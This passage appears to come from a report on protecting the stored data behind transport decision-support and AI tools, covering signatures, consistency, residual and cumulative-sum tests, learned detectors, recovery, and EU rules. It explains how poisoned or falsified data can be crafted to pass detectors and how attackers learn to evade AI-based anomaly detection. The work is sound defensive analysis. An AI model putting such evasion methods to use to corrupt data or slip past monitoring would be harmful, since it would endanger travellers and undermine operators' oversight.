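The recommendation on signatures is good advice against data poisoning, but it applies less directly to live decision support because it covers data used to train and adjust models. A dispatching tool may read a new timetable entry every few minutes after training has ended. A railway can apply the same methods to those entries, but it has to decide for itself what the tool should do when a check fails during a shift.

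Much of the guidance concerns data from the public web, but one of its examples is relevant to transport. Wikipedia publishes copies of its pages at known times, so an attacker can time a false edit to be copied before anyone corrects it. The guidance cites an estimate that attackers could alter as much as 6.5% of Wikipedia in this way. Aeronautical databases also have a fixed timetable, the AIRAC schedule, so an attacker with access could make a false change just before the data closes for the next edition. The guidance suggests freezing edits for long enough to review them before release, which would suit a monthly database much better than a list of temporary speed restrictions.

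There is little public evidence of how widely transport organisations follow such advice. Chivers (2016), in *Control Consistency as a Management Tool*, analysed a survey of fewer than ten European air traffic organisations. The survey was carried out to test security guidance that EUROCONTROL, the European air traffic body, published in 2008. The organisations reported having 68% of the most basic controls and 53% of those at the third of six levels, which Chivers considered appropriate for many of them. Checking and authenticating the data used by air traffic systems was among the main gaps. Audits of US air traffic systems from the same period found similar problems.

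The sample was small, anonymous and voluntary, and the organisations may have improved a great deal since. Still, the survey shows that an organisation can have a strong safety culture and basic gaps in data security.

### Changes after signing

A digital signature is valid only for the exact data that was signed, and transport data usually changes form between its source and its user. A surveyor may record a runway's length as 3,658 metres. A supplier then converts this to 12,001 feet, combines it with data from other countries, and packs the result into a format for one model of aircraft. These changes are legitimate, but the surveyor's signature no longer matches the data.

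Each organisation in the chain therefore has to check the signature on what it receives, make its changes, and sign the result. It should also keep the hash of the original so an investigator can trace the value back. The pilot's tablet checks only the last signature, so the pilot depends on every earlier organisation having checked properly. An attacker who alters the data inside the supplier's conversion software will get the supplier's genuine signature on the false value.

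ICAO's rules cover only part of this chain. They require integrity from the source of the data to the "next intended user", meaning whoever receives it from the national information service, which may be a commercial supplier rather than a pilot. ICAO refers to a separate industry standard for processing the data and leaves end users responsible for checking the accuracy and integrity of what they receive.

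A useful check is to send the published value back to its source. If the surveyor converts the published 12,001 feet to metres and gets the 3,658 originally measured, neither an error nor an attack has changed the length on the way. This works best if the surveyor compares it with the original notes rather than a database the attacker could also have changed.

AI tools add processing steps between stored records and their use. A tool that combines 200 data streams may average, round or fill in values before its model uses them. Signatures can protect each stream up to that point, but the software that prepares the data needs its own protection.

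### Old equipment and new cryptography

Older equipment may have too little computing power to check a signature, no way to receive new keys, or no space for a signature in its messages. A 32-bit CRC takes 4 bytes, and a common modern signature takes 64. Under one of the new US standards designed to resist quantum computers, the smallest signature takes 2,420 bytes. The longest message from a standard European balise is about 128 bytes, too short to hold this signature.

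A railway or airline can put a newer computer in front of the old one to check signatures and pass on only the data that passes the check. This protects data on its way in, but not from an intruder who changes it inside the old system or on the cable between the two computers.

Signature checks can also cause disruption. If a certificate expires overnight, a pilot's tablet may reject an accurate runway database an hour before departure. The airline then has to choose between delaying the flight, using data it cannot verify, and switching to a fallback procedure. Frequent false rejections would give staff a strong reason to turn the checks off.

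Equipment that stays in service for decades may also outlast the security of its cryptography. On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that they had found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet, though not in the new US post-quantum standards. They said they were moving their own systems to those standards by mid-2027. The companies did not name the affected methods, so transport organisations cannot yet tell which equipment is at risk. These organisations still have good reason to list where they use older cryptography and to buy equipment whose cryptographic methods they can replace.

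Newer signature methods can have weaknesses too. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes an attack, found with an AI model, that significantly weakened HAWK, a signature method designed to resist quantum computers. The attack affected no systems in use. A record system that can change its signature method is therefore safer than one permanently tied to a single method.

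Maintenance records need particular care because a signature made today may still be needed in 30 years to show that a part's record is genuine. An organisation can re-sign its old records with a stronger method, but it has to do so before anyone can forge the old signatures. After that, it could no longer tell a genuine old record from a forged one by its signature alone.

### False values with valid signatures

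Even with perfect cryptography, a digital signature shows only that a particular key signed a particular value. In the 2020 weight error, the airline's own system produced the false total, so a signature on the load sheet would have been valid. A mechanic's signature would also be valid on a record of an inspection that never took place. NSA, CISA, FBI and partners similarly say that signed provenance information can help establish where content came from but cannot on its own establish that the content is true.

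An organisation therefore also has to test the value itself, either for plausibility or against something outside the database. ICAO suggests comparing data with an independent source, repeating calculations on separate systems and, for critical data, flying an aircraft to check. These tests are much easier for some records than others. Someone can measure a runway again years later, but once a mechanic has closed up an engine, confirming an inspection may require taking the engine apart.

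## Detecting false data from its content

Software can test a validly signed value by comparing it with a permitted range, a related record, past behaviour or a source outside the database. An attacker who knows which comparison the software makes can often choose a value that passes.

### Range and consistency checks

A range check rejects values outside fixed limits. If a database accepts runway lengths between 500 and 5,500 metres, it will reject 36,580 metres, which a clerk might enter by typing an extra digit. But it will accept 4,658 metres, the false Heathrow length that Pen Test Partners used, because the limits have to allow for the few real runways that are about that long.

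A consistency check compares records that ought to agree. Aeronautical databases usually hold the coordinates of both ends of a runway, so software can calculate the distance between them and compare it with the stored length. In the Heathrow test, the two figures would have differed by about 1,000 metres. Similar checks can flag records of a train leaving a station before it arrives, or of the same part being fitted to two aircraft at once. An attacker can pass the runway check by changing the coordinates as well as the length, but must know about the check and have access to both records.

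In *Using Ontologies to Detect Anomalies in the Sky*, Morel (2017) designed a set of such rules for air traffic control. The software translates messages on a control centre's network into a common vocabulary and searches them for signs of trouble, such as an aircraft that moves in a physically impossible way or a track that stops abruptly. The same searches can detect emergencies and breaches of air traffic rules, so an alert does not necessarily mean an attack. Morel found that new rules often needed new concepts in the vocabulary, which suggests that such a system would need continual updating.

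### The residual test

Simple arithmetic connects many transport records. Suppose counters at a road junction record 100 vehicles entering in an hour, 60 leaving by the north road and 40 leaving by the east road. The counts agree because every vehicle that enters also leaves. The table shows what happens if an attacker changes some of the counts.

| Change | Entering | Leaving north | Leaving east | Discrepancy |
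|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 60 | 40 | 0 |
| North count lowered | 100 | 50 | 40 | 10 |
| North and entry counts lowered | 90 | 50 | 40 | 0 |
| Ten vehicles moved from north to east | 100 | 50 | 50 | 0 |

An attacker who lowers only the north count leaves ten vehicles unaccounted for. If the attacker also lowers the entry count to 90, the numbers agree again, and no check on these three counts alone can reveal the change.

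Software can apply the same idea to hundreds of measurements by finding the set of flows that fits them all best. The difference between a recorded value and its best-fit value is called the residual. When only the north count is false, the best fit has 53.3 vehicles leaving north and 43.3 leaving east, which implies 96.7 entering. Each recorded count therefore differs from its best-fit value by 3.3. The software squares the residuals, adds them and takes the square root, which gives about 5.8. It raises an alarm if this result exceeds a threshold.

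All three residuals are the same size in this example, so the test shows that something is wrong but not which count is false. Counts from neighbouring junctions could help identify the false one.

Real counters miss a few vehicles, so the residual is rarely zero even without an attack. Engineers therefore choose a threshold that ordinary errors seldom exceed, but an attacker can hide a small change below it. Gualandi and Papadopoulos point out in *Worst-Case Impact Assessment of Multi-Alarm Stealth Attacks Against Control Systems* that detectors with thresholds can produce false alarms and still leave some attacks undetectable.

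### Changes that leave the residual the same

Liu, Ning and Reiter (2009), in *False Data Injection Attacks against State Estimation in Electric Power Grids*, worked out a general condition for undetectable changes. Grid operators use readings from many meters to estimate the state of the network, and a residual test screens out bad readings. The underlying model is z = Hx + e, which has four parts:

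- x is the list of unknown true values. At the junction these are the flows leaving north and east, 60 and 40.
- H is a table of numbers, called a matrix, that gives each measurement's dependence on the unknowns. At the junction its rows are (1, 1) for the entry count, (1, 0) for the north count and (0, 1) for the east count.
- e is the list of measurement errors.
- z is the list of recorded measurements.

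The attacker chooses a false change c to the unknown values and adds a = Hc to the measurements. This leaves the residual unchanged. In the proof, x̂ is the best-fit estimate before the attack.

1. The original residual is z − Hx̂.
2. The added values correspond exactly to a change of c in the unknowns, so the new best-fit estimate is x̂ + c.
3. The new residual is (z + Hc) − H(x̂ + c). The two Hc terms cancel, which leaves z − Hx̂ again.

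To make ten northbound vehicles disappear, the attacker sets c to (−10, 0). Multiplying by H gives (−10, −10, 0), so the attacker lowers the entry and north counts by ten and leaves the east count unchanged. The third row of the table shows this attack. The attacker can make c as large as they like without affecting the residual, so a stricter threshold does not help detect the attack.

With *m* measurements and *n* unknowns, Liu and colleagues show that an attacker who controls any *m* − *n* + 1 measurements can always construct such a change. At the junction, that is 3 − 2 + 1 = 2 counts. In a standard test grid with 300 connection points and 1,122 meters, the formula gives more than 800 meters. That number is enough whichever meters the attacker controls, but an attacker who can pick the best ones needs far fewer. In the simulations, four meters were enough at the weakest point of the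 grid, and ten were usually enough to put a chosen error into a chosen value. *Graph-based Cyber Security Analysis of State Estimation in Smart Power Grid* (2016) describes how an attacker can use the layout of a grid to find the smallest set of meters to alter.

The attacker also has to know H, which depends on how the grid is connected, and alter several readings before the control centre uses them. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that both are difficult. Altering several readings may be much easier in a transport database, because one command may change them all, whereas an attacker on the grid might have to break into each meter separately. An insider probably also knows the consistency rules.

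The proof applies to linear models, and many transport relationships are not linear. Travel time, for example, rises faster and faster as a road fills up. But even when relationships are nonlinear, if an attacker replaces the data with a complete and consistent description of a different but possible situation, software cannot detect the substitution from those data alone. Brooker's scenario of matching false statements in several documents is the same problem with text instead of numbers.

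### Sources the attacker cannot alter

A measurement that the attacker cannot change limits which false values will look consistent, but one such measurement is not always enough. If the junction's entry count comes from a protected camera, the attacker can no longer lower it to 90. But the attacker can still move ten vehicles from the north count to the east count, as in the last row of the table, because the total stays at 100.

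With two protected counts, the attacker can change only one number, and any change to it leaves a discrepancy. More generally, the same equation shows that an undetectable change has to leave every protected measurement as it was. If those measurements are enough to calculate all the unknowns, the only such change is zero. A system with *n* unknowns therefore needs at least *n* protected measurements to rule out undetectable changes.

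Few organisations could afford to protect every record, but they can protect the values that matter most. If the traffic manager cares only about the north road, one protected counter there establishes its count directly, whatever the attacker does to the other two.

A source can also be independent because it measures a later effect of the same event. Qadeer, Murguia and colleagues used a model of two connected stages in a water treatment system to detect attacks from downstream of where they happened. A traffic manager could similarly compare the northbound count with the next junction's entry count a few minutes later, provided the attacker cannot alter both.

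Many stored records are not measurements, and no equation connects them to other records, so staff have to find outside evidence for each kind. The table gives some possibilities.

| Stored record | Possible independent evidence | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Runway length | A new survey or satellite image | Does not show whether part of the runway is closed today |
| Airport arrival capacity | Landings per hour achieved in similar conditions | Says little if the airport was not busy |
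| Passengers on a train | Weight measured by the train's suspension | Approximate, and available only after boarding |
| Replacement of a part | Stock records and the return of the old part | May share a database or password with the maintenance record |

As with two pilots' tablets loaded from the same false database, several copies of one record do not count as several sources.

### Slow drift and the cumulative-sum test

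A residual test that examines one reading at a time can miss a small error that recurs every day. In *Limiting the Impact of Stealthy Attacks on Industrial Control Systems*, Urbina, Giraldo and colleagues demonstrated this on a room-sized water treatment plant. In one attack, a pump kept adding acid while its reported status was off. The team had set two tests to a false-alarm probability of 1%. The test that added up past deviations raised an alarm, but the test of single readings did not.

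The most common test with a memory is the cumulative sum, or CUSUM. It keeps a running total S, which starts at zero. After each reading, the software updates it:

S(new) = max(0, S(old) + *r* − *b*)

Here *r* is the size of the latest discrepancy and *b* is an allowance for ordinary error. If the total, *S*, exceeds a limit, *τ*, the software raises an alarm and resets *S* to zero.

An attacker might shorten the recorded duration of an aircraft's flights so that a part appears to have fewer hours of use. The airline compares each recorded duration with flight-tracking data, and the two normally differ by about 3 minutes. It sets *b* to 5 minutes and τ to 40 (all figures are invented). For simplicity, this example assumes that the attacker can see the tracking data and keep the discrepancy exactly constant.

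| Minutes removed per flight | Rise in S per flight | Flights until the alarm | Minutes removed by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 10 | 5 | 75 |
| 9 | 4 | 11 | 99 |
| 6 | 1 | 41 | 246 |
| 5 | 0 | No alarm | No limit |

The delay is roughly τ divided by (*r* − *b*). A smaller change takes longer to detect and can do more total harm before the alarm. If the attacker hides 5 minutes per flight, S never leaves zero, so over 1,000 flights they can hide 5,000 minutes, or about 83 hours. If those flights average three hours each, an inspection due after 3,000 hours would come nearly 3% late. That may be acceptable for a part with a generous safety margin but not for one close to its limit.

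Over *n* flights without an alarm, the total discrepancy can be at most *nb* + τ, which here is 5,040 minutes. A test that only rejected single discrepancies above 15 minutes would allow up to 15,000 minutes over the same flights. The cumulative sum therefore reduces the total discrepancy a patient attacker can introduce, but cannot eliminate it.

Murguia and Ruths (2017), in *Characterization of Model-Based Detectors for CPS Sensor Faults/Attacks*, explain that if the allowance *b* is too small, S grows even without an attack and eventually causes a false alarm, however high the limit τ. If *b* is too large, it can hide an attack. Once engineers have chosen *b*, they set τ to get an acceptable false-alarm rate, which is one divided by the average number of readings between false alarms. With one reading per flight, an airline with 500 flights a day and a false-alarm rate of 1 in 1,000 would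 have to investigate a false alarm every two days on average.

*Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II*, a textbook chapter on quality control, suggests setting the allowance to half the shift that staff want to detect quickly. A persistent shift of one standard deviation (a measure of the typical error) then triggers an alarm after about 10 readings on average, if the limit is five standard deviations. A test that flags single readings more than three standard deviations from the expected value takes about 44 readings and gives false alarms slightly more often. These figures assume that ordinary errors are independent and follow a bell curve.

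Murguia and Ruths also calculated the most harm an attacker could do without triggering any alarm, assuming that the attacker knows the whole system and can alter every sensor. The harm depends on whether old errors fade. If half of an error disappears at each step, a hidden error of 5 at every step can build up to no more than 10. But if the system carries old errors forward in full, the total error can grow without limit. This can happen with a part's total flying hours, because any minute left out of one flight's record stays out of the total.

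Staff can often detect this kind of attack by comparing total flight times with the totals from tracking data. Ordinary timing errors go in both directions and mostly cancel, so over 1,000 flights they would add up to about two hours, far less than the attacker's 83. This works only if the attacker can't alter the tracking data and both sets of times cover the same part of each flight.

### Training a detector against an attacker

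The tests described so far require someone to write a rule or equation for normal behaviour. This is difficult for a whole city's traffic, so researchers have turned to detectors that learn from examples. An attacker can, however, learn to evade these detectors.

Eghtesad, Vorobeychik and Laszka (2026), in *Adversarial Reinforcement Learning for Detecting False Data Injection Attacks in Vehicular Routing*, trained an attacker and a detector against each other. The attacker makes roads look slower than they are, so that navigation apps send drivers on worse routes. Other researchers had already carried out a similar attack with real phones, slowly pulling a cart of them running Google Maps along a street until the service rerouted traffic away from it.

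In the simulation, the attacker knows the road network and the location and destination of every vehicle. At each step it adds false delays to the travel times that drivers' apps use. The detector uses those travel times and a short history to decide whether to raise an alarm. A correct alarm ends the attack, and a false alarm carries a fixed penalty.

The attacker and the detector both use reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions and adjusts its behaviour according to the rewards it receives. Training starts with an attacker that does nothing and a detector that never raises an alarm. A new attacker learns to beat the current detector, and then a new detector learns to beat the current attackers. The software keeps the earlier versions and calculates the best mixture of them for each side. It repeats this process until neither side can gain much by changing, which game theorists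 call an equilibrium.

Against the strongest attacker found in this way, the detector limited the increase in total travel time to 35% on a 6-junction network, 24% on a 20-junction network, and 38% on a 24-junction model of Sioux Falls, South Dakota. These results were 4%, 34% and 14% better, respectively, than those of the best alternative defence. The training method is an advance on testing against a fixed list of attacks. But the attacker could still cause considerable delays, since a 38% increase would turn an average trip of 30 minutes into one of about 41.

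The simulation also made detection easier in two ways. The number of vehicles making each trip varied by only 0.05%, far less than real traffic varies from day to day, so the detector had little harmless variation to mistake for an attack. A correct alarm stopped all false data immediately, whereas a real operator would first have to work out which data to distrust. The published results are travel times and do not show how many false alarms drivers or operators would face in a real city. Eghtesad and colleagues also acknowledge that their learned strategies are approximate, so a more effective attacker than the one they trained may exist.

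### Detectors for aircraft position broadcasts

There is more research on ADS-B, the position broadcasts that the Malmö controllers practised with. These are live signals, but the results are still useful for stored data, because a detector that looks for slow changes in a sequence of broadcasts could also check stored values.

In *New Machine Learning Approaches for Intrusion Detection in ADS-B*, Ngamboé, Marrocco and colleagues (2025) trained two kinds of neural network on real flights, first to predict the next message of a genuine flight and then to separate genuine flights from ones the team had altered. The alterations grew by 82 feet of altitude, 1.9 knots of speed or 1 degree of heading with every message. With messages ten seconds apart, the altitude attack looks like a climb of about 490 feet a minute, which is ordinary for an airliner.

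The team measured performance with the F1 score, which combines the share of alarms that are correct with the share of attacks that the detector catches. The better network, an xLSTM (a design that keeps a running memory of the sequence), scored 98.9%. The other, a transformer (the design behind most language models), scored 94.3%. The xLSTM took 7.26 seconds to give an answer, while the transformer took 2.1. A seven-second delay is long for a controller handling busy airspace but would hardly matter when checking a maintenance record.

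Ngamboé and colleagues then tested an attack that was not in the training data, in which an aircraft appeared to stop in mid-air. The scores fell to 91.0% and 83.2%. A simple rule that flags any airliner reported as hovering would catch this attack, which is a good reason to keep such rules alongside a learned detector.

The training attacks may also have been easier to detect than they look, because each changed one field and the data included both altitude and vertical speed. If an aircraft's altitude rises while its reported vertical speed stays at zero, the data are inconsistent, and the networks may have learned to detect that. A careful attacker would change both fields together, just as the attacker at the junction changes two counts.

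In *Test Data Generation for False Data Injection Attack Testing*, Cretin, Vernotte and colleagues (2020) built a tool that alters recordings of real flights and used it to test a detector published by Habler and Shabtai. The detector learns to compress and reconstruct sequences of 15 messages from genuine flights. If it reconstructs a new sequence badly, it flags the sequence as abnormal.

The team recreated five alterations from the detector's original tests: random noise, a segment from another route, a slow drift in altitude, a slow drift in speed, and the removal of four out of every five messages. The detector caught the first four alterations but missed the removal, possibly because the new recordings had different gaps between messages.

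They then added an alteration of their own, which moved the reported position of an Oslo-to-Paris flight about 100 km off its true path over at least 60% of the journey. The detector's anomaly score stayed far below the alarm threshold. The tool had changed nearly 5,000 messages, so if the deviation grew steadily, each message added only about 20 metres to it. The detector examines 15 messages together, and over that span the deviation would grow by about 300 metres. A comparison with the filed route or with radar would easily have exposed a 100 km error, so examining a longer run of messages or checking an independent source would have improved detection more than a better neural network.

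### From synthetic attacks to real operations

Cretin and colleagues note that air traffic control has no public history of false data injection attacks, so researchers have to invent their test data. A detector that scores well on invented attacks can recognise the changes its testers thought of, but the score is fairly weak evidence that it would recognise others, as the Oslo flight shows.

The ordinary data in such tests may be unrealistic too. Ngamboé and colleagues discarded flights with missing or incomplete messages, but a working detector would have to handle such flights every day. Tantawy (2022), in *On the Elements of Datasets for Cyber Physical Systems Security*, warns that outside disturbances can cause false alarms if the training data do not record them. In transport, a detector without information about a strike, a snowstorm or a football match might flag its effects as an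 attack.

The reported scores are even harder to interpret because attacks are rare in real traffic. Half the flights in the ADS-B training data were attacked, and the final test also had far more attacks than real traffic would. In that test, the xLSTM caught 99% of attacks and wrongly flagged 1.2% of genuine data. If only one sequence in 10,000 were false, a detector with the same rates would raise about 120 false alarms for each attack it caught, and its F1 score would drop from 98.9% to below 2%. Accuracy would be even less informative, because a detector that never raised an alarm would be right 99.99% of the time in that case.

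A detector may also flag false data correctly but misidentify the cause. Tantawy argues that physical measurements alone may not distinguish an attack from an equipment failure, and recommends combining them with evidence from computers and networks. For stored records, that evidence includes the edit log. A suspicious passenger count is more likely to be an attack if an unfamiliar account changed it at three in the morning than if a door sensor has been failing all week, although an insider working normal hours would not leave this clue.

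Learned detectors probably suit records that change constantly, such as travel times, passenger loads and flying hours, because these provide plenty of examples to learn from. They are much less useful for runway lengths, which change so seldom that staff can confirm every edit with an outside source.

An attacker who knows how a detector works will avoid the changes it catches. If a detector catches 99 of 100 kinds of alteration, it scores 99% on a test that uses each kind once, but it never catches an attacker who uses only the remaining kind. Urbina and colleagues found that their detector with a memory easily caught several random attacks on the water plant and would have earned a perfect detection rate. They argue that such results are misleading, and propose measuring how much harm an attacker can do without raising an alarm, at a given rate of false alarms.

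That measure is more useful to a transport organisation than an F1 score, because staff can compare the result with a safety margin. In the flying-hours example, it is 84 hours of hidden use over 1,000 flights, and an engineer can judge whether the part would survive that. But the calculation assumes the flight-tracking data are genuine. If the attacker can alter those too, the two sources will agree and the hidden error has no limit.

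## Fallback, recovery and the rules that require them

When a check raises an alarm, staff have to decide what to do with the tool before they know whether its data are false. They can stop it, run it on older data they trust, or keep it running but apply stricter limits than it recommends. *Cybersecurity in the age of digitalisation*, an article from CANSO, the trade association for air navigation providers, includes one example of a worst case: the corruption of data that controllers use to make decisions. The article's aims for a security strategy include keeping systems working when an attacker has compromised parts of them.

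### Stop, go back or tighten the limits

Suppose a check suggests that somebody has raised an airport's recorded arrival capacity to 40 aircraft an hour, and 38 are due in the next hour. The airport can accept 40 if the alarm is false, but only 30 if it is genuine. Without the tool, managers must plan by hand and can accept only 25. The airport last confirmed its capacity a month ago, at 36, and its lowest capacity in similar weather has been 30. The table compares the possible responses (all the figures are invented).

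| Response | Arrivals accepted | Flights held needlessly if the alarm is false | Arrivals beyond capacity if the alarm is genuine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carry on as before | 38 | 0 | 8 |
| Stop the tool | 25 | 13 | 0 |
| Use the last confirmed figure | 36 | 2 | 6 |
| Keep the tool but cap arrivals at 30 | 30 | 8 | 0 |

Here the cap prevents the overload and holds fewer flights than stopping the tool would, but it works only because staff know which record is in doubt. If an intruder could have edited any record in the database, staff cannot tell which limits to tighten, and stopping the tool may be the only safe choice.

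Older data can be dangerous if conditions have changed. The railway that had 42 speed restrictions in the morning later imposed five and lifted three. If the control room goes back to the morning's list, trains will slow down needlessly in three places and run too fast in five. Applying every restriction that appears in either the morning's list or the current one is safer. The combined list would still miss a new restriction that the attacker has deleted, so the control room also has to ask the track engineers what they imposed that day.

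How sure staff should be before they act depends on the cost of a false alarm. Suppose each aircraft costs 1 unit if it waits at the gate and 3 units if it waits in the air. If the alarm is genuine, the cap moves eight aircraft from the air to the gate, which cuts the cost from 24 units to 8 and saves 16. If the alarm is false, the cap wastes 8 units. The cap therefore reduces the average cost only if more than one in three such alarms are genuine (8/(8 + 16)).

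If a runway length is doubtful, the crew might take off at full thrust as a precaution, which wears the engines slightly more. If the harm this could prevent is 10,000 times as large as the extra wear, the precaution is worthwhile even if only about one alarm in 10,000 is genuine. A detector that raises 120 false alarms for each attack would justify full thrust but not the cap on arrivals. Organisations therefore need to choose a separate response for each kind of record in advance, because few people will do this arithmetic during a busy shift.

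### When the attacker wants a stop

An attacker can cause disruption without forging a believable value. Changing one character in a signed list of speed restrictions requires no stolen key or knowledge of railways, but it makes the signature check fail. If the equipment then slows every train on the line, that single edit causes widespread delays. After repeated stops, staff may also switch the check off, which would make a less noticeable attack easier.

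False alarms could cause the same trouble without any attacker. If each of SMART's 200 or so data streams produced one false alarm every 1,000 hours, and any alarm stopped the whole tool, the tool would stop about every five hours. It would usually be better to exclude only the suspect stream and tell the operator that it is missing.

A railway can also keep using the last list that passed the check until that list expires. With a 12-hour expiry time, an attacker has to block updates for up to 12 hours before trains slow down. But the equipment would not receive new restrictions during that time, so staff would have to radio them to drivers. A shorter expiry time reduces this danger but makes it easier for an attacker to disrupt service.

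### Recovering from a false record

A mechanic who finds a worn wheel bearing that the maintenance database lists as new can quickly correct that entry, but whoever changed it may have changed others. A full recovery has four stages.

The railway has 64 nightly backups, and staff can use them to find when the entry was falsified, since the oldest still has the correct version. They check a backup from the middle of the period to see whether the change came before or after it, then check the middle of the remaining half, and so on. If the entry stayed false once it had changed, six checks are enough to find the first night with the false entry. The edit log may then show which account made the change and what else that account altered. Staff also need to find out when the intruder first got in, because there may be earlier false records that nobody has noticed.

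After finding altered records, staff need to identify the decisions and models that used them. The maintenance tool makes 50 recommendations a day, so it has made 1,500 since the change. If it saved the version of every record it used, staff might find that only 12 recommendations relied on altered entries. Reviewing those 12 at ten minutes each would take two hours. Without that history, staff would have to review all 1,500, which would take 250 hours. They should start with decisions that still have an effect, such as a postponed inspection, because a decision to hold a train three weeks ago needs no correction.

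If the railway retrains its prediction model every week, at least four versions have learned from the false data, and correcting the database does not correct them. Some systems build each new version by adjusting the previous one, so errors can carry over. In that case, staff have to go back to the last model trained before the attack and retrain from there. A detector trained on the same data also needs retraining, because it may have learned to treat the false values as normal.

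Before restoring a trusted copy of the database, staff have to remove the intruder's access, or the intruder can alter the restored data. They load a backup from before the attack and compare its hash with one kept outside the system. They should keep a copy of the altered database as evidence.

**Re-entering legitimate changes.** The restored database is 30 days out of date, so at 60 changes a day it lacks 1,800 changes, most of them genuine. Software can reapply those with valid signatures from people whose accounts are not under suspicion. If 100 are left to confirm by hand at 15 minutes each, the work takes 25 hours. Staff should start with changes that make operations more cautious, such as newly discovered defects. Until they finish, the railway can treat any part without a confirmed recent inspection as due for one.

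An organisation can avoid most of this work by correcting only the false records it has found. That is reasonable if it has a complete log of the intruder's edits, protected by a copy held elsewhere. Without such a log, staff would be relying on a database that may still contain false values.

To plan for fallback and recovery, an organisation has to know the minimum capabilities it needs to operate safely. In September 2024 the FAA tried to identify its own minimum while testing how well it could keep operating after a cyberattack on several air traffic systems. *Aviation Cybersecurity* (2026), a July report by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for the US Congress, describes this test but not its findings or recommendations.

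### Part-IS and European aviation

Part-IS, the EU's rules on information security in aviation, requires organisations to prepare for such incidents. The main regulation, *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2023/203* (2023), has applied since 22 February 2026. It covers airlines, maintenance organisations, air traffic service providers and training organisations, among others, but exempts some operators of small aircraft. A companion regulation took effect in October 2025, according to EASA's *Part-IS is now fully applicable* (2026).

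Part-IS covers the stored data behind advisory tools if a security failure could affect aviation safety. Each organisation has to identify the equipment, systems, and "data and information" its activities depend on, including services from others. These duties apply whether or not the software uses AI, and whether or not a person makes the final decision. An airline would therefore have to consider both the runway database on its pilots' tablets and any outside company that hosts its maintenance records.

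The organisation rates each risk by how likely the threat is and how severe the safety consequences would be. It has to reduce any risk it finds unacceptable, and its measures must not create new unacceptable risks to aviation safety. An organisation that adds an automatic stop therefore has to consider what could happen if an attacker triggers it.

Part-IS also requires organisations to detect departures from a set performance level, contain an attack, and control how the affected systems fail. They must then bring those systems to a safe state within a recovery time they set in advance. They must notify their regulator of any incident or weakness that may pose a significant risk to safety as soon as they know about it, and send a report within 72 hours unless exceptional circumstances prevent this.

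The detection rule is better at catching breakdowns than believable false values. A tool that reads a false capacity figure may run at its usual speed and produce an ordinary-looking recommendation, so its performance matches the expected level. The 72-hour limit also does not help until someone discovers the false record.

A less prominent rule on record-keeping may help more. It requires organisations to keep records of security events that could later reveal an undetected incident, and to re-examine them on a schedule they choose. These records could help to date the first false entry, but organisations can discard them after re-examining them, perhaps within months, while a false maintenance entry can stay in use for years.

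### NIS2 and the cost of delay

Part-IS is about safety, so it may not cover a false record that only causes delays. NIS2, the EU's general cybersecurity directive of 2022, fills much of this gap. It covers most medium-sized and large organisations in important sectors, including airlines, airports, air traffic control, railways and road traffic management. Its definition of security expressly includes the integrity of stored data.

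NIS2 requires these organisations to manage cybersecurity risks with measures that include incident handling, backups, disaster recovery and checks on suppliers. They must send an early warning of a significant incident within 24 hours, a fuller notification within 72 hours, and a final report within a month of that notification. An incident can be significant if it causes severe disruption or financial loss, even if nobody was in danger. An attack that lowered an airport's recorded capacity and delayed hundreds of flights would probably qualify.

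NIS2 takes effect through national laws, so the details differ between countries. Under Part-IS, an organisation that meets equivalent requirements in the EU's 2016 cybersecurity directive also complies with Part-IS. NIS2 has since replaced that directive, and references to the old directive now count as references to NIS2.

Neither law specifies how an organisation should recognise a false timetable entry or decide which older copy to trust. This flexibility is sensible, given how much transport systems differ, but an organisation could meet the general duties with a recovery plan that covers only ransomware and power cuts.

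### Article 15 of the AI Act

Article 15 of the EU's AI Act deals more directly with attacks on AI. It requires high-risk AI systems to be suitably accurate, robust and secure, and to resist attempts by unauthorised outsiders to alter their outputs by exploiting weaknesses. Where appropriate, developers must include measures against data poisoning and against inputs designed to make a model err. A draft European standard described in iTeh's *prEN 18282* gives criteria for judging whether such measures are adequate.

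Article 15 is less clear about a false runway length, since the take-off app itself works correctly. The wider rule on altering a system's outputs would probably cover an intruder who changed that number, but it fits less well when an employee enters a false value through an authorised account.

These requirements were due to apply from 2 August 2026. In July 2026 the EU postponed them through the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), mainly because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The treatment of transport now depends on the sector:

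| Sector | Does Article 15 apply directly? | Timing |
|---|---|---|
| Road traffic management | Yes, if the AI is a safety component | From 2 December 2027 |
| Rail | No, but the Commission must take it into account when writing rail rules for AI safety components | No fixed date for the resulting rules |
| Aviation | No, but the Commission must take it into account when writing aviation rules for AI safety components | No fixed date; EASA has published proposals |

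A second date, 2 August 2028, applies to AI in certain regulated products, such as lifts and medical devices. High-risk AI in use before the relevant date generally has to comply only if its design changes significantly, but systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. A city's existing traffic tool could therefore run for more than two years after December 2027 before Article 15 applies to it.

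The sectors differ because the AI Act lists road traffic among the kinds of critical infrastructure in which AI safety components are high-risk, but relies on existing safety laws for rail and aviation, which already have their own approval procedures and regulators. The July regulation extended the duty to consider the AI Act's requirements to seven more articles of the EU's main aviation safety law, to close gaps in the original text.

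A component qualifies as a "safety component" if its intended purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety or property, or if its failure or malfunction would endanger people or property. Under the July regulation's explanatory text, AI intended solely to improve performance or efficiency does not have a safety function. A tool that recommends lower speed limits in fog would probably qualify, while one that only spreads traffic across several routes probably would not.

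This could exclude many advisory tools, because developers decide the intended purpose and usually present these tools as ways to save time and fuel. The second part of the definition limits this discretion. However, when a tool gives dangerous advice because somebody changed a record, the software has worked as designed, so it is unclear whether regulators would call that a malfunction.

### EASA's proposals for advisory AI

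In November 2025 EASA published its first proposed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation. They respond to the part of the AI Act that contains Article 15, and EASA intends them as a general framework that could extend to more areas of aviation. *EASA opens first artificial intelligence consultation* (Bailey, 2025) reported that the agency planned a second proposal in 2026 to add the framework to the rules for each area. Airlines do not yet have to follow the proposed specifications.

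In June 2026 EASA also published a draft of its technical guidance for a ten-week consultation. According to the agency, the draft adds reinforcement learning and symbolic AI, which uses explicit rules or logic. Including symbolic AI matters for transport because some advisory tools rely on rules rather than learning from examples.

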